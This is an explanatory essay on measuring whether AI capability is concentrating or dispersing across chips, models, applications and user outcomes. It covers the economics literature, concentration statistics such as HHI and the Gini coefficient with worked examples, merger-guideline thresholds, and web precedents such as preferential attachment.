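# Measuring whether AI is concentrating or dispersing capability, layer by layer

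## What does it mean for AI capability to be concentrated or dispersed?

Artificial intelligence reaches its users through a supply chain. Firms design chips and install them in data centres, developers use the chips to train models, they or other firms build products on the models, and people use the products at work and at home. Economists, competition authorities and writers on AI risk all ask whether this chain puts capability into fewer hands or more. Concentration is the degree to which a few holders account for most of a quantity, such as chips or revenue, and dispersal is a fall in concentration over time. A claim about either needs to specify the quantity and the point in the chain where it is measured. People often omit this when they cite the many new chatbots as proof that no firm dominates AI, or cite one chipmaker's lead as proof that a firm soon will.

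### Four layers and one request

Writers divide the AI supply chain into different layers. Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, counts four, with data included in models. A slightly different four are more useful for examining who ends up holding capability. Computing power covers chips and the data centres that house them. Models are the trained systems that turn an input into an answer. Applications are the products people open, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. User outcomes are what people get from using AI, such as hours saved, money earned or mistakes made. Supply-chain diagrams tend to omit outcomes because nobody sells them.

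Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat assistant and asks whether the landlord can raise the rent before the year is up. The assistant is the application. It adds its own instructions and sends everything to a model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Software splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Chips in a data centre then run the model's calculations on those tokens and produce the reply one token at a time. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. The model's supplier typically bills the application's maker for input and output tokens, while the tenant pays a flat subscription or nothing. The outcome is what happens to the tenant as a result, who might save a lawyer's fee or misunderstand the lease.

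When a tenant asks an AI legal assistant a question, four companies can help produce the reply. A small legal-advice firm might sell the assistant and license its model from a developer, which rents space from a cloud company, which bought its processors from a chip designer. Or one company can do nearly everything. Google designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail and Google Docs. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm operates at several layers. The two cases look the same to the tenant, and a count of legal assistants on sale would not show how many models or data centres they rely on.

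### How developers make and release a model

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) separates three costs that shape the economics of the model layer. The largest is pre-training, in which a developer runs vast amounts of text through a network and adjusts its parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that determine how it responds. The developer pays for all of this before serving any customers. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further for a narrower purpose, for example on a hospital's treatment records, costs far less because it needs less data and computing. Inference, which is running the trained model, costs little per request, but the cost recurs with every request.

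Pre-training a model costs a lot, but each use costs little. This creates large economies of scale, since each new customer lowers the average cost per customer. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can copyedit a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday, which lets its developer recover the cost of pre-training from many industries. A model that others adapt is called a base model, and a model made from it by fine-tuning, compression or some other adaptation is called a derivative.

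Developers also choose how much access to give to a finished model. People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls or licenses. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer discloses the training data. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes options between keeping a model secret and fully publishing it, such as access for approved researchers, access through an API, and downloads with some components held back. These restrictions don't always work. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to academics and others case by case, and about a week later the files were circulating publicly.

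An open licence can also carry conditions. Meta's later Llama licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept the model from rival social networks. Open weights free users from depending on the model's developer, but anyone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it.

### Owning, controlling, using and benefiting

"Capability" can refer to ownership, control, access or benefit, which can change independently. Ownership means holding title to the chips, the weights or the company. Control is the power to decide who may use a system, at what price and for what purposes. Access is being able to use the system, and benefit is being better off as a result.

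Seger and colleagues drew a closely related distinction when they found AI companies using "democratisation" for several different aims. They separate wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and a wider say in its governance, and they warn against treating wider use as a stand-in for the others. Companies have an interest in the confusion because selling a product to more people then counts as democratising it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes the same criticism and reserves "democratisation" for collective decision-making among people who are in some sense equals.

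Access, benefit, ownership and control do not always go together. A drug-discovery model may be available to only a few pharmaceutical researchers because it could also help someone design a toxin, but anyone who needs the resulting medicine can benefit. Ownership and control can also be separate. As of 2024, Microsoft's investment had made it the exclusive cloud provider to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Korinek and Vipra judged that this gave Microsoft significant leverage over OpenAI, whose models it was also starting to compete with. Those who control a model can also restrict access to it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its Mythos models only to selected companies, citing cybersecurity. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, treats that decision as a competition problem too, because the selected companies gained an advantage over those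 left out.

Access to AI can widen while control over it narrows. In a hypothetical market, ten companies each run an assistant with ten million users. Five years later, two companies are left, with 500 million users each. Access has grown from 100 million people to a billion, but the number of companies that can raise the price, close an account or change what the assistant refuses to do has fallen from ten to two. AI in this market is therefore spreading when measured by access and concentrating when measured by control. Neither measure captures how much the billion users gain.

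In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) fears something like this for personal agents, programs that carry out errands such as booking a restaurant or comparing insurance plans. Colville welcomes the prospect of ordinary people getting what until recently only expert users had, but worries that one company or a handful will end up running the agents through which everybody else deals with the world. Growth in the number of users can't confirm or refute this warning about where the market could go.

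### Level, direction and contestability

Concentration has a level and a direction, and people often confuse the two. If the largest supplier's share of a market falls from 90 to 70 per cent, with the loss going to small rivals, the market has dispersed but is still highly concentrated. A market can also be concentrating from a low level, as when the largest share rises from 10 to 20 per cent at the expense of smaller firms. Summary statistics such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and the Gini coefficient describe the level on one date, so establishing a direction requires measuring on at least two dates with the same method.

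Equally concentrated markets can differ in contestability, which is how easily a newcomer or follower can displace a leader. Suppose the top firm holds 70 per cent of each of two markets. In one, customers can leave in an afternoon and the top firm changes every year. In the other, the same firm has led for a decade and customers who leave lose years of stored data. Market shares at a single moment would not show this difference. The OECD considers the critical issue to be whether AI markets will stay contestable, beyond how concentrated they are at a given moment. It names the conditions for contestability as limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no exclusionary behaviour.

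How easily customers can switch suppliers varies by layer. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* contrasts a social network, which people cannot easily leave while their friends remain, with an API call, which sends tokens out and gets tokens back. A business making such calls can change suppliers by changing its configuration, and it can use several at once (multi-homing). A consumer whose agent holds years of preferences and has access to a dozen accounts would find it much harder to switch, even if the agent runs on the same model.

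For a market to be contestable, customers must be able to switch easily, and new firms must be able to build something for them to switch to. Korinek and Vipra point to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok-2 model reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding. They took this as a sign of how contestable the frontier was for anyone willing to spend enough. But if only three very rich firms can spend that much, turnover at the top does not disperse capability, because nearly everyone else is still shut out.

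A high level of concentration also does not prove that a firm has market power, the ability to hold prices above what competition would allow. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that shares can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, and that a broad national figure may not correspond to any market in which firms compete. The conclusion can depend on how the market is defined. In comments to the US Justice Department in 2024, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of early antitrust intervention in AI, argued that there is no single "AI market" but many distinct goods and services, some of which compete with products that contain no AI.

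### Three positions

Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, the journal version of their 2024 working paper, argue that the cost of building models creates a "strong tendency toward concentration" in AI, although they call present competition fierce and say there would be little reason for concern if it stayed so. In a hypothetical market where all developers together earn 100 a year before paying for pre-training, and a competitive model costs 20 a year, there is room for five developers. If the cost rises to 50, there is room for only two. If earnings also grow to 250, there is room for five again. Korinek and Vipra say they don't know whether costs or earnings will rise faster. They also describe a feedback loop specific to AI, in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one sooner and so pulls further ahead.

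ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* begins, "Predictions of AI-driven monopoly have outpaced the evidence," and finds that durable market power and demonstrable harm to competition remain elusive after several years of investigations and investment. ICLE's 2026 white paper, *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, makes the fuller argument that data cannot be the barrier regulators supposed, because Google and Meta held enormous stores of it and still lost the early lead in chatbots to OpenAI, a start-up. It also argues that a model's users gain little when other people start using it, which makes it less likely that a single supplier will take the whole market. On this view, how quickly leadership can change matters more than who leads today, and even a challenger that fails can put competitive pressure on the leader.

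The OECD finds new entrants, falling prices and frequent changes in who leads among model developers, but structural concentration in chips and cloud computing. It expects the risks to competition across the supply chain to persist and intensify, partly because the same large firms operate at several layers and can favour their own products.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. ICLE's best evidence concerns models and chatbots, where Korinek and Vipra also saw fierce competition, and turnover among chatbots does not show that the supply of chips is open. Present rivalry also does little to refute a forecast of future concentration, so it is important to say in advance what would count against the forecast. The obvious candidate would be a sustained fall in the cost of building a competitive model relative to what such a model earns. There is still disagreement about the record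 so far. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, review the concerns about concentration they published in 2024 and conclude that many "have been borne out", with computing power still the worst bottleneck.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possible futures, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, value moves to applications. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, value moves to infrastructure. If they are expensive and stay distinct, the leading labs could earn oligopoly profits. If they are cheap but specialised, whoever holds an industry's data benefits. Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four futures, though at different layers, and suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every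 one.

### Why the answer matters

The most familiar reason to care about concentration is its effect on prices. A supplier without close rivals can charge more. Open-weight models limit how much more, because customers can switch to a somewhat weaker model that they run themselves or rent from a competing host. However, the OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the cost of using AI can rise even as the price per token falls.

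Political power is harder to measure and may matter more. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI came to do most cognitive work, a concentrated market would give its leading companies power well beyond the economy. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes one way this could happen. As criminals, fraudsters and rival armies start using AI, the police, auditors and armed forces will need AI to counter them, and states will come to depend on whoever supplies it. Cotra judged in June 2026 that the top few companies were very close in capability, but she warns that one could pull ahead, particularly if AI speeds up AI research.

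Dispersal is not necessarily good. Korinek and Vipra accept that competition can tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and that publishing a model's weights would be unacceptable if the model posed severe risks.

Resilience depends on how many users share a point of failure. Gambacorta and Shreeti worry that banks relying on the same models and data may all react the same way at once in a crisis and deepen it. Countries that import their AI services face export controls, service interruptions and price rises that they can do little to prevent. Having a thousand different applications gives limited protection if they all call one model in one company's data centres, because a single outage can stop them all.

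## Which statistics measure concentration, and when do they disagree?

Every common measure of concentration starts from a list of shares. An analyst picks a quantity, such as the tokens that AI models process in a month, and divides each company's amount by the total. The measures reduce that list to one number in different ways, so one can rise while another falls on the same data. In the formulas below, n is the number of holders, such as companies, and s₁, s₂, … sₙ are their shares, as fractions that add up to 1.

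### Measures of level

The concentration ratio is the sum of the largest few shares. For the top four holders, CR4 = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, with shares ranked from largest to smallest. It suits markets where companies disclose little, because it requires figures for only a few companies and the total. But it ignores how the leaders divide their combined share. CR4 is 80 per cent whether four firms hold 20 per cent each or one holds 77 per cent and three hold 1 per cent each. The choice of four firms over three or five is also arbitrary.

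The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) covers the whole list:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) sums the squares of firms' market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A firm with 40 per cent of the market adds 0.16 to the index, a hundred times the 0.0016 that a firm with 4 per cent adds. HHI is also the probability that the same company processed two tokens picked at random from the market.

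If all n holders have equal shares, HHI is 1/n, the lowest it can be for that number of holders. Inequality among them raises it according to the formula HHI = 1/n + n × (variance of the shares). The index therefore combines how few holders there are with how unequal they are, and nobody can recover either from HHI alone. A value of about 0.5 could mean two equal rivals, or one firm with 70 per cent of the market and hundreds of tiny ones.

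The effective number of holders, 1/HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. An HHI of 0.25, for example, corresponds to four firms. This is easier to picture than a sum of squares, but it has the same limitations, and people can mistake it for the actual number of firms, even though a market with an effective number of four may contain hundreds.

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, compares every holder with every other. With the holders now ranked from smallest to largest,

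G = 2 × (1×s₁ + 2×s₂ + … + n×sₙ) / n − (n + 1) / n

The Gini coefficient equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen holders, divided by the average holding. It does not reflect the number of holders, so two equal firms and two thousand equal firms both have a Gini of 0. It also depends heavily on who counts as a participant. If four firms each have 25 per cent of sales, counting another 96 registered companies that have yet to sell anything raises the Gini from 0 to 0.96, even though no firm's sales have changed. HHI stays at 0.25 because it sums squared shares, and the added companies' shares are zero.

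Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how uncertain an observer would be about which company processed a randomly chosen token:

H = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + sₙ ln sₙ)

Entropy is 0 for a monopoly and ln n for n equal firms, so unlike the other measures it falls as a market concentrates. The exponential of entropy, e^H, is another effective number of holders, and it gives small firms more weight than 1/HHI does. That sensitivity is a weakness because the shares of small firms are usually the hardest to measure.

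### Four firms and 96 entrants

Suppose four firms each hold 25 per cent of a market, and then 96 small firms enter and split 20 per cent of it equally, leaving each of the original four with 20 per cent. The new HHI is 4 × 0.2² + 96 × (0.2/96)² ≈ 0.1604. When a market has two groups of firms and all firms within a group are the same size, the Gini is the top group's share of the market minus its share of the firms. Here 4 per cent of the firms have 80 per cent of the market, so the Gini is 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

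| Measure | Before entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration ratio (top four) | 100% | 80% |
| HHI | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Effective number, 1/HHI | 4 | 6.2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.76 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.39 | 2.52 |
| Effective number from entropy | 4 | 12.5 |

The market has become less concentrated by HHI, but its Gini has gone from perfect equality to extreme inequality. Both results are correct because the two statistics measure different things. HHI is the better measure of how much customers depend on a few suppliers, and that dependence has fallen because each leader has lost a fifth of its business to new companies. To measure how evenly business is spread among the companies in the market, the Gini is more suitable. It rose because a typical entrant sells one ninety-sixth of what a leader sells, whereas the four original companies had equal sales.

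*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports both HHI and the Gini coefficient for downloads of open-weight models, because HHI emphasises the market leaders while the Gini covers all participants equally.

The two effective numbers in the table, 6.2 and 12.5, also differ, but only because they weight the 96 entrants differently. Neither is the true number of competitors. A customer who could switch to any entrant tomorrow might prefer the higher figure, while one who needs a supplier with spare capacity might prefer the lower.

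HHI and the Gini both fall if the list of firms stays fixed and business moves only from a larger firm to a smaller one, without the smaller overtaking the larger. Disagreements come from firms entering or exiting, or from some business moving to smaller firms while other business moves to larger ones, as when the leader loses ground to the runner-up and the smallest firms shrink.

The choice of statistic also depends on the layer. HHI is informative for chips and models, which have few suppliers. It is nearly useless for measuring concentration among users, because each person's share is tiny. If the heaviest 1 per cent of a million users account for half of all use, and use is even within that group and among everyone else, HHI is about 0.00003, which looks like perfect dispersal, while the Gini coefficient is 0.49.

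### Turnover and persistence

None of these measures depends on who holds which share. If a leader with 70 per cent of a market and a follower with 30 per cent trade places, HHI is 0.58 both before and after. Detecting the change of leader requires a measure of how each competitor's share changes over time.

Rank turnover is the fraction of the top group that drops out between two dates. If three of January's top five are still in it in December, turnover is 40 per cent. Leader persistence is how long the same company stays first, or the proportion of periods in which the previous period's leader leads again. A finer measure adds up the absolute change in every firm's share and halves the total, which gives the proportion of the market that moved between firms. If two firms with shares of 70 and 30 per cent swap places, it is 40 per cent.

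Ranks are a crude guide to contestability. Two firms with shares of 20.1 and 19.9 per cent can swap places every month without much consequence, while a leader can fall from 60 to 35 per cent and still rank first. Ranks also depend on when they are measured. If a developer regains the lead with a new release each December and loses it each spring, data collected each December will miss the changes that monthly data would show. Turnover can also come from the same three companies taking turns in the lead, so it helps to count newcomers separately.

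### When part of the market is unobserved

AI companies publish few figures, and a list of shares often ends in a large "others". The owners of AI chips, for instance, do not all disclose what they have. HHI can still be useful in these cases, because missing data can move it only so far. Let K be the sum of the known squared shares, r the share of the market that is unobserved, and m the largest share that any single unobserved firm could have. Then

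K ≤ HHI ≤ K + r × m

Each unobserved share u is between 0 and m, so u² is between 0 and m × u. Summing u² over all the unobserved firms gives a total between 0 and m × r.

Suppose the three largest firms have 40, 20 and 10 per cent, and nobody knows who has the other 30. K is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.21. No other firm can have more than 10 per cent, so m is 0.10 and r × m is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. HHI therefore lies between 0.21 and 0.24, and the effective number of firms between about 4.2 and 4.8. HHI would reach the upper limit if three more firms had 10 per cent each. If the three known firms were the ones that published figures, and not necessarily the largest, a single hidden firm could have the whole 30 per cent, and the upper limit would rise to 0.30.

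Two shortcuts give worse answers. The first treats "others" as one company, even when the ranking shows that it can't be one, which adds r² and gives 0.30. The second drops "others" and rescales the known shares to total 100 per cent, which gives 0.43, about twice the true figure.

The Gini cannot be bounded as tightly, because it depends on how many small firms there are. If three firms of equal size hold the missing 30 per cent, the Gini is 0.30 and HHI is 0.24. If 300 equal firms hold it, the Gini rises to 0.69, while HHI falls only slightly, to 0.21. An analyst who knows the leaders well and the rest poorly can therefore report HHI with some confidence, but not the Gini.

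### Four choices that can reverse a result

**The unit counted** can determine whether concentration appears to rise or fall. Suppose one developer sells 50 of every 100 tokens and ten rivals sell 5 each, all at the same price. A year later, the leader sells 40 of every 100 but charges three times as much as its rivals, who now sell 6 each. Measured in tokens, its share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent and HHI from 0.28 to 0.20. Measured in revenue, its share has risen to 67 per cent and HHI to 0.46. Tokens are better for tracking where the work gets done, and revenue is better for tracking who gets paid.

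Download counts also need cleaning, because automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without anyone using them. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, which fetches a small Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its routine tests. They count at most one download per user per day. Even so, download counts don't distinguish between someone who ran the model once and someone who built a service on it for a million customers.

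HHI depends on where the market's boundary is drawn, and national and world HHI can move in opposite directions. If ten countries of equal size each have their own monopoly supplier, HHI is 1 in every country and 0.1 for the world. Suppose five of the suppliers then fail and the other five expand abroad, until every country has two suppliers with 50 per cent each and every supplier has a fifth of the world market. HHI has then halved to 0.5 in each country and doubled to 0.2 for the world. The national figure describes customers' choices if they can buy only from suppliers active in their own country, while the world figure describes how many companies control the technology.

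A cut-off for small participants also sets the boundary of the population being measured. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but only 2.4 per cent of downloads. The exclusion hardly changes the leaders' shares, but a Gini coefficient then describes a very different population.

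HHI depends on which entity is credited with each share. Combining two holders with shares a and b into one raises HHI by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. HHI by parent company is therefore never lower than HHI by subsidiary, and HHI by country is never lower than HHI by company, provided each holder belongs to only one group. The difference can be very large for adapted models. If a thousand teams each fine-tune the same developer's base model and get equal numbers of downloads, HHI is 0.001 when the teams are credited and 1 when the base model's developer is. Longpre and colleagues regard both ways of assigning credit as valid and use each for different analyses.

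HHI depends on whether a company and its part-owner are counted as one firm or two. Microsoft has a large investment in OpenAI but also competes with it, so neither count is fully accurate. An analysis should therefore compute HHI both ways.

Grouping by country can be just as awkward. In the country rankings that Longpre and colleagues compiled for downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, the largest entry, at 38.7 per cent, is users with no known affiliation. Squaring that share as if it belonged to one country would add 0.15 to HHI.

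HHI can differ depending on whether it is calculated for a stock, such as all the chips in data centres, or a yearly flow, such as this year's chip purchases. Suppose one company buys the only 100 chips in existence, and the next year a rival buys all 100 new ones. HHI for the stock falls from 1 to 0.5, but HHI for purchases stays at 1 because each year has a single buyer. The stock is the better guide to who can train a large model now, while the flow is more useful for seeing where the market is heading, although one big order can distort it.

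The country that leads in model downloads can depend on the period measured. Over the full period Longpre and colleagues studied, the United States accounted for 27.5 per cent of downloads and China for 6.3 per cent. Among models created in the final year, from August 2024 to August 2025, China led with 17.1 per cent to the United States' 15.8 per cent. Both sets of figures count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, which keeps old models from dominating the results. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in its platform's importance but also had the internal records needed to clean the data.

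### The thresholds that competition authorities use

Competition authorities use HHI mainly to screen mergers. They multiply it by 10,000, so 0.18 appears in their documents as 1,800. They look at both the level after the merger and the rise it causes, which is the 2ab from above.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the current US merger guidelines in December 2023, and these were still in force in late 2026. The agencies presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 guidelines returned to the lower thresholds that the agencies had used from 1982 to 2010. Under a second test, new in 2023, the agencies also presume that such a merger is illegal if the merged firm would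 have more than 30 per cent of the market and HHI would rise by more than 100.

In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that the 2023 Merger Guidelines remained in effect, though many lawyers had expected the Trump administration to drop them. He argued that wholesale rewriting is expensive and that constant turnover damages the agencies' credibility. Assefi (2025), in *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, confirmed the decision to the Justice Department's antitrust staff. The Global Legal Post describes it as a source of continuity at the start of the new administration, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still presents the 2023 text as the agencies' guidelines.

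According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the European Commission adopted new guidelines in December 2026 for mergers notified after 1 January 2027. They replace the 2004 guidelines for mergers between competitors and the 2008 guidelines for other mergers, such as a cloud company buying a model developer. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* compares the old thresholds with those in the Commission's April 2026 draft, but the final text may differ from that draft.

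| Rules | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | HHI above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100; or merged share above 30% and a rise of more than 100 | Presumed illegal, unless the firms rebut it |
| EU, 2004 (competitors) | Merged share below 25%; or HHI below 1,000; or HHI of 1,000–2,000 and a rise below 250; or HHI above 2,000 and a rise below 150 | Concerns unlikely |
| EU, 2008 (other mergers) | HHI below 2,000 and merged share below 30% | Concerns unlikely |
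| EU, April 2026 draft (all mergers) | Merged share below 25%; or HHI below 1,000; or HHI of 1,000–2,000 and a rise below 250; or merged share below 50% and a rise below 150 | Concerns unlikely |

If a merger crosses the American threshold, the firms must show that the deal is harmless. The European thresholds are safe harbours, and regulators examine a merger outside them more closely but don't presume it is harmful. Both sets of thresholds apply only to mergers, so an HHI of 1,900 is not illegal anywhere, and a company that reaches 80 per cent of a market by winning customers triggers none of these tests.

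Checking each merger's effect on HHI can also miss a series of small acquisitions. In the market with 96 entrants, a leader that buys one of them raises HHI by about 8 points on the authorities' scale. If it bought all 96 in turn, no single purchase would add more than 17 points, yet HHI would climb from about 1,600 to 2,800 and the buyer's share would double to 40 per cent. The 2023 American guidelines allow the agencies to examine such a series as a whole. The new European guidelines cover "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a young rival to stop it from becoming a threat, but they also contain an "innovation shield" for purchases of start-ups that raise no competition problem. Both provisions matter for AI, where large companies may buy start-ups long before they have any market share, so the purchases would not change HHI.

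### Is concentration evidence of market power?

Many economists think that concentration is poor evidence of market power, and a textbook model shows why. Two firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to supply, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus the total quantity. If a unit costs either firm 40 to make, each supplies 20 units and the price is 60. If one firm then finds a way to make a unit for 10, it expands to 40 units and its rival shrinks to 10. HHI rises from 0.50 to 0.68, but the price falls to 50. If the two firms had instead merged with their costs still at 40, HHI would have risen to 1 and the price to 70. You therefore can't tell from a rise in HHI whether customers are better or worse off unless you know something about what caused it.

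Two firms may also have no power over price. If their products are interchangeable, both have spare capacity and customers buy the cheaper one, each firm has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to cost. HHI would still be at least 0.5. Two equally good models sold through APIs might come close to this kind of competition.

Critics of the 2023 American merger guidelines object that markets are difficult to define. They also say that the agencies cited experience and evidence since 2010 to justify the lower thresholds without specifying either, and that studies of prices after past mergers are too imprecise to favour a threshold of 1,800 over 2,500. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that courts might not follow the agencies in treating market structure as important in its own right.

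Defenders of HHI can point to the same Cournot model. In it, the firms' share-weighted average margin, as a fraction of the price, equals HHI divided by the price elasticity of demand (roughly, the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1 per cent). When the efficient firm in the example cut its costs, the average margin rose from 33 to 68 per cent of the price. The firm kept most of the saving, because its costs fell by 30 per unit and the price fell by only 10. HHI tracked the firms' power to charge more than cost quite well, even though customers were better off. The efficiency argument shows that concentration can accompany lower prices, but not that concentration is harmless.

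Merger thresholds also cover a narrower case than the critics' favourite examples. They apply to a rise in HHI caused by removing a competitor, and the merging firms can still present evidence that the deal will cut costs enough to benefit customers. HHI is therefore defensible as a quick first screen for mergers, even if the 1,800 threshold is somewhat arbitrary. It is a much weaker test of competition in an industry where no merger has taken place. There it makes more sense to look at how prices change when a rival enters, or how many customers leave after a price rise. Profits are a poor substitute in AI because a developer spending heavily on its next model can lose money even when its customers cannot easily leave.

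The objection also does not apply to political power or resilience, because a supplier with 90 per cent of the market and very thin margins could still cut off a country or have an outage that stops most of the world's use.

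## How did the internet combine a few dominant sites with mass participation?

Since the 1990s the web has let almost anyone publish at very little cost, yet a few sites have taken most of the audience. It is the nearest precedent for AI because it spread to billions of people while a handful of companies came to dominate it. People have drawn opposite conclusions from its history, depending on whether they count publishers or measure the attention those publishers get.

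### Preferential attachment

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, explained how a network that anyone can join ends up with a few giants. They started from a map of 325,729 web pages. The fraction of pages with k incoming links fell roughly in proportion to k^−2.1. This pattern is called a power law, and it means that each doubling of k divides the number of pages by the same factor, here a little over four. Most pages have only one or two incoming links, and a very few have thousands.

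Their model produces this kind of pattern from simple steps:

1. Start with a few pages.
2. Add a new page, which makes m links to pages that already exist.
3. Choose the targets at random, giving each existing page a probability equal to its share of all links so far.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The third step is preferential attachment. Suppose six pages have 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 links, counting each link at both of its ends. A seventh page is added with one link. That link has a 4 in 10 chance of going to the first page, a 2 in 10 chance of going to the second and a 1 in 10 chance of going to each of the others. If it goes to the first page, that page's chance of getting the next link rises to 5 in 12.

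A page with twice as many links as another gains new ones twice as fast, and older pages have had more time to gain them. If each new page makes m links, a page that joined at step s has on average m√(t/s) links by step t. With m = 5, the 100th page has about 50 links by step 10,000, and the 2,500th has about 10. The fraction of pages with more than k links is m²/k², so 1 per cent have more than 50. The fraction with exactly k links is about 2m²/k³, which is a power law with an exponent of 3.

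Barabási and Albert then removed each ingredient in turn. When new pages linked to existing pages with equal probability, heavily linked pages almost disappeared. When they kept the preference but added no new pages, the power law appeared only for a while, and eventually every page linked to every other. Derek de Solla Price had described a very similar process in the 1960s for scientific papers, which gain citations partly because they already have many. According to Newman's review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, few scientists knew of this work until Barabási and Albert rediscovered the idea and renamed it.

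The model explains why hubs exist better than it explains why a few sites dominate. In a pure power law with exponent γ, the top fraction p of pages holds p^((γ−2)/(γ−1)) of all links. With the model's exponent of 3, the top 1 per cent of pages hold 10 per cent of links. With the web's exponent of 2.1, they would hold about 66 per cent, though a slightly higher exponent of 2.2 would give only 46 per cent. The biggest hub's share also shrinks as the model network grows. The first page has about 0.5 per cent of all links when there are 10,000 pages and 0.05 per cent when there are a million. Since hubs in the model lose share even as they gain links, a site whose share keeps rising must have some further advantage, such as a better product or users who attract other users.

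Two computer scientists, Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman, soon found no correlation between a site's age and its number of links, although preferential attachment alone would give older sites the most links (recounted in Benkler 2006, *The Wealth of Networks*). They proposed that sites grow at different rates, perhaps because some are more interesting or spend more on marketing. Barabási and Albert replied that older sites did have more links on average, but they had to add an individual growth rate for each site to their equations, which allows a newcomer to overtake an established leader. *Competitive Dynamics of Web Sites* models another route to dominance, in which sites compete for the same users. As competition gets stronger, the market shifts suddenly from many thriving sites to a few with almost all the users.

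Researchers also disagree about how common power laws are. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) found that only 4 per cent of 927 network data sets from biology, technology, social life and other fields met their strictest criteria. In 88 per cent of cases, a log-normal distribution, which can also be very uneven, fitted at least as well. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) counters that many real networks pass once the test allows for their limited size.

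Only 15 of Broido and Clauset's data sets described networks of information, so their result is weak evidence about the web, which was uneven whichever curve fits it best. But they point out that several processes besides preferential attachment produce a power law, though *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) observes that scientists often take the curve as evidence of preferential attachment. If a few AI models have most of the downloads, we can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether they became popular because they were already popular or because they were better.

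### Speaking and being heard

Benkler, a Harvard law professor, accepted that links were distributed extremely unequally across sites but denied that the web was turning into another mass medium. He argued that the hope that everyone could be a pamphleteer was the wrong standard, because no large democracy has ever let everyone speak and be heard by everyone else. He instead compared the web with commercial television and newspapers, where a small number of professional editors decided what the public saw.

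The web looked open by that standard. Sites on the same subject linked mostly to each other, and links were spread less unevenly within these small clusters. A few sites still had far more links than the rest, but many others had dozens or even hundreds. A well-connected site in a cluster could pass a good post on to larger sites and eventually to the whole web. Benkler also cited research from around 2001 which found that about 28 per cent of the web formed a core in which visitors could get from any page to any other by following links. His favourite example was a site calling for a boycott of advertisers on Sinclair, an American television company. The site drew 300,000 visitors in its first week. Benkler conceded that one success could not refute the statistics, and it is hard to know how many similar sites nobody visited.

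In *The Myth of Digital Democracy*, Hindman (2008) reports that hundreds of thousands of Americans blogged about politics, but blogs received a minuscule portion of web traffic. According to The New Atlantis' review, *The True Face of Digital Democracy*, Hindman used browsing records from nearly 10 million US households and found that a few sites had the overwhelming majority of visits. Another reviewer, Slee (2010), writes that Hindman also studied the links among 3 million American political pages. Hindman found that a small set of successful sites dominated each political topic, and concluded that although the internet may have made it easier to speak, "it remains difficult to be heard". His later book, *The Internet Trap*, extends the argument to business. According to The Conversation, it claims that market forces send the vast majority of traffic and profit to an exceedingly small group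 of sites.

Benkler mostly measured how many people could publish and how their work could spread, while Hindman measured how the audience was divided. In a hypothetical cluster of 300 sites about housing policy, three sites might have 5,000 incoming links each and the other 297 might have 20 each. The top three would have 72 per cent of the links, which fits Hindman's account, but readers could still reach each small site through 20 links, which fits Benkler's. Someone with a new idea about rent control would still have a poor chance of reaching the public, but a better one than when only a newspaper editor could print it.

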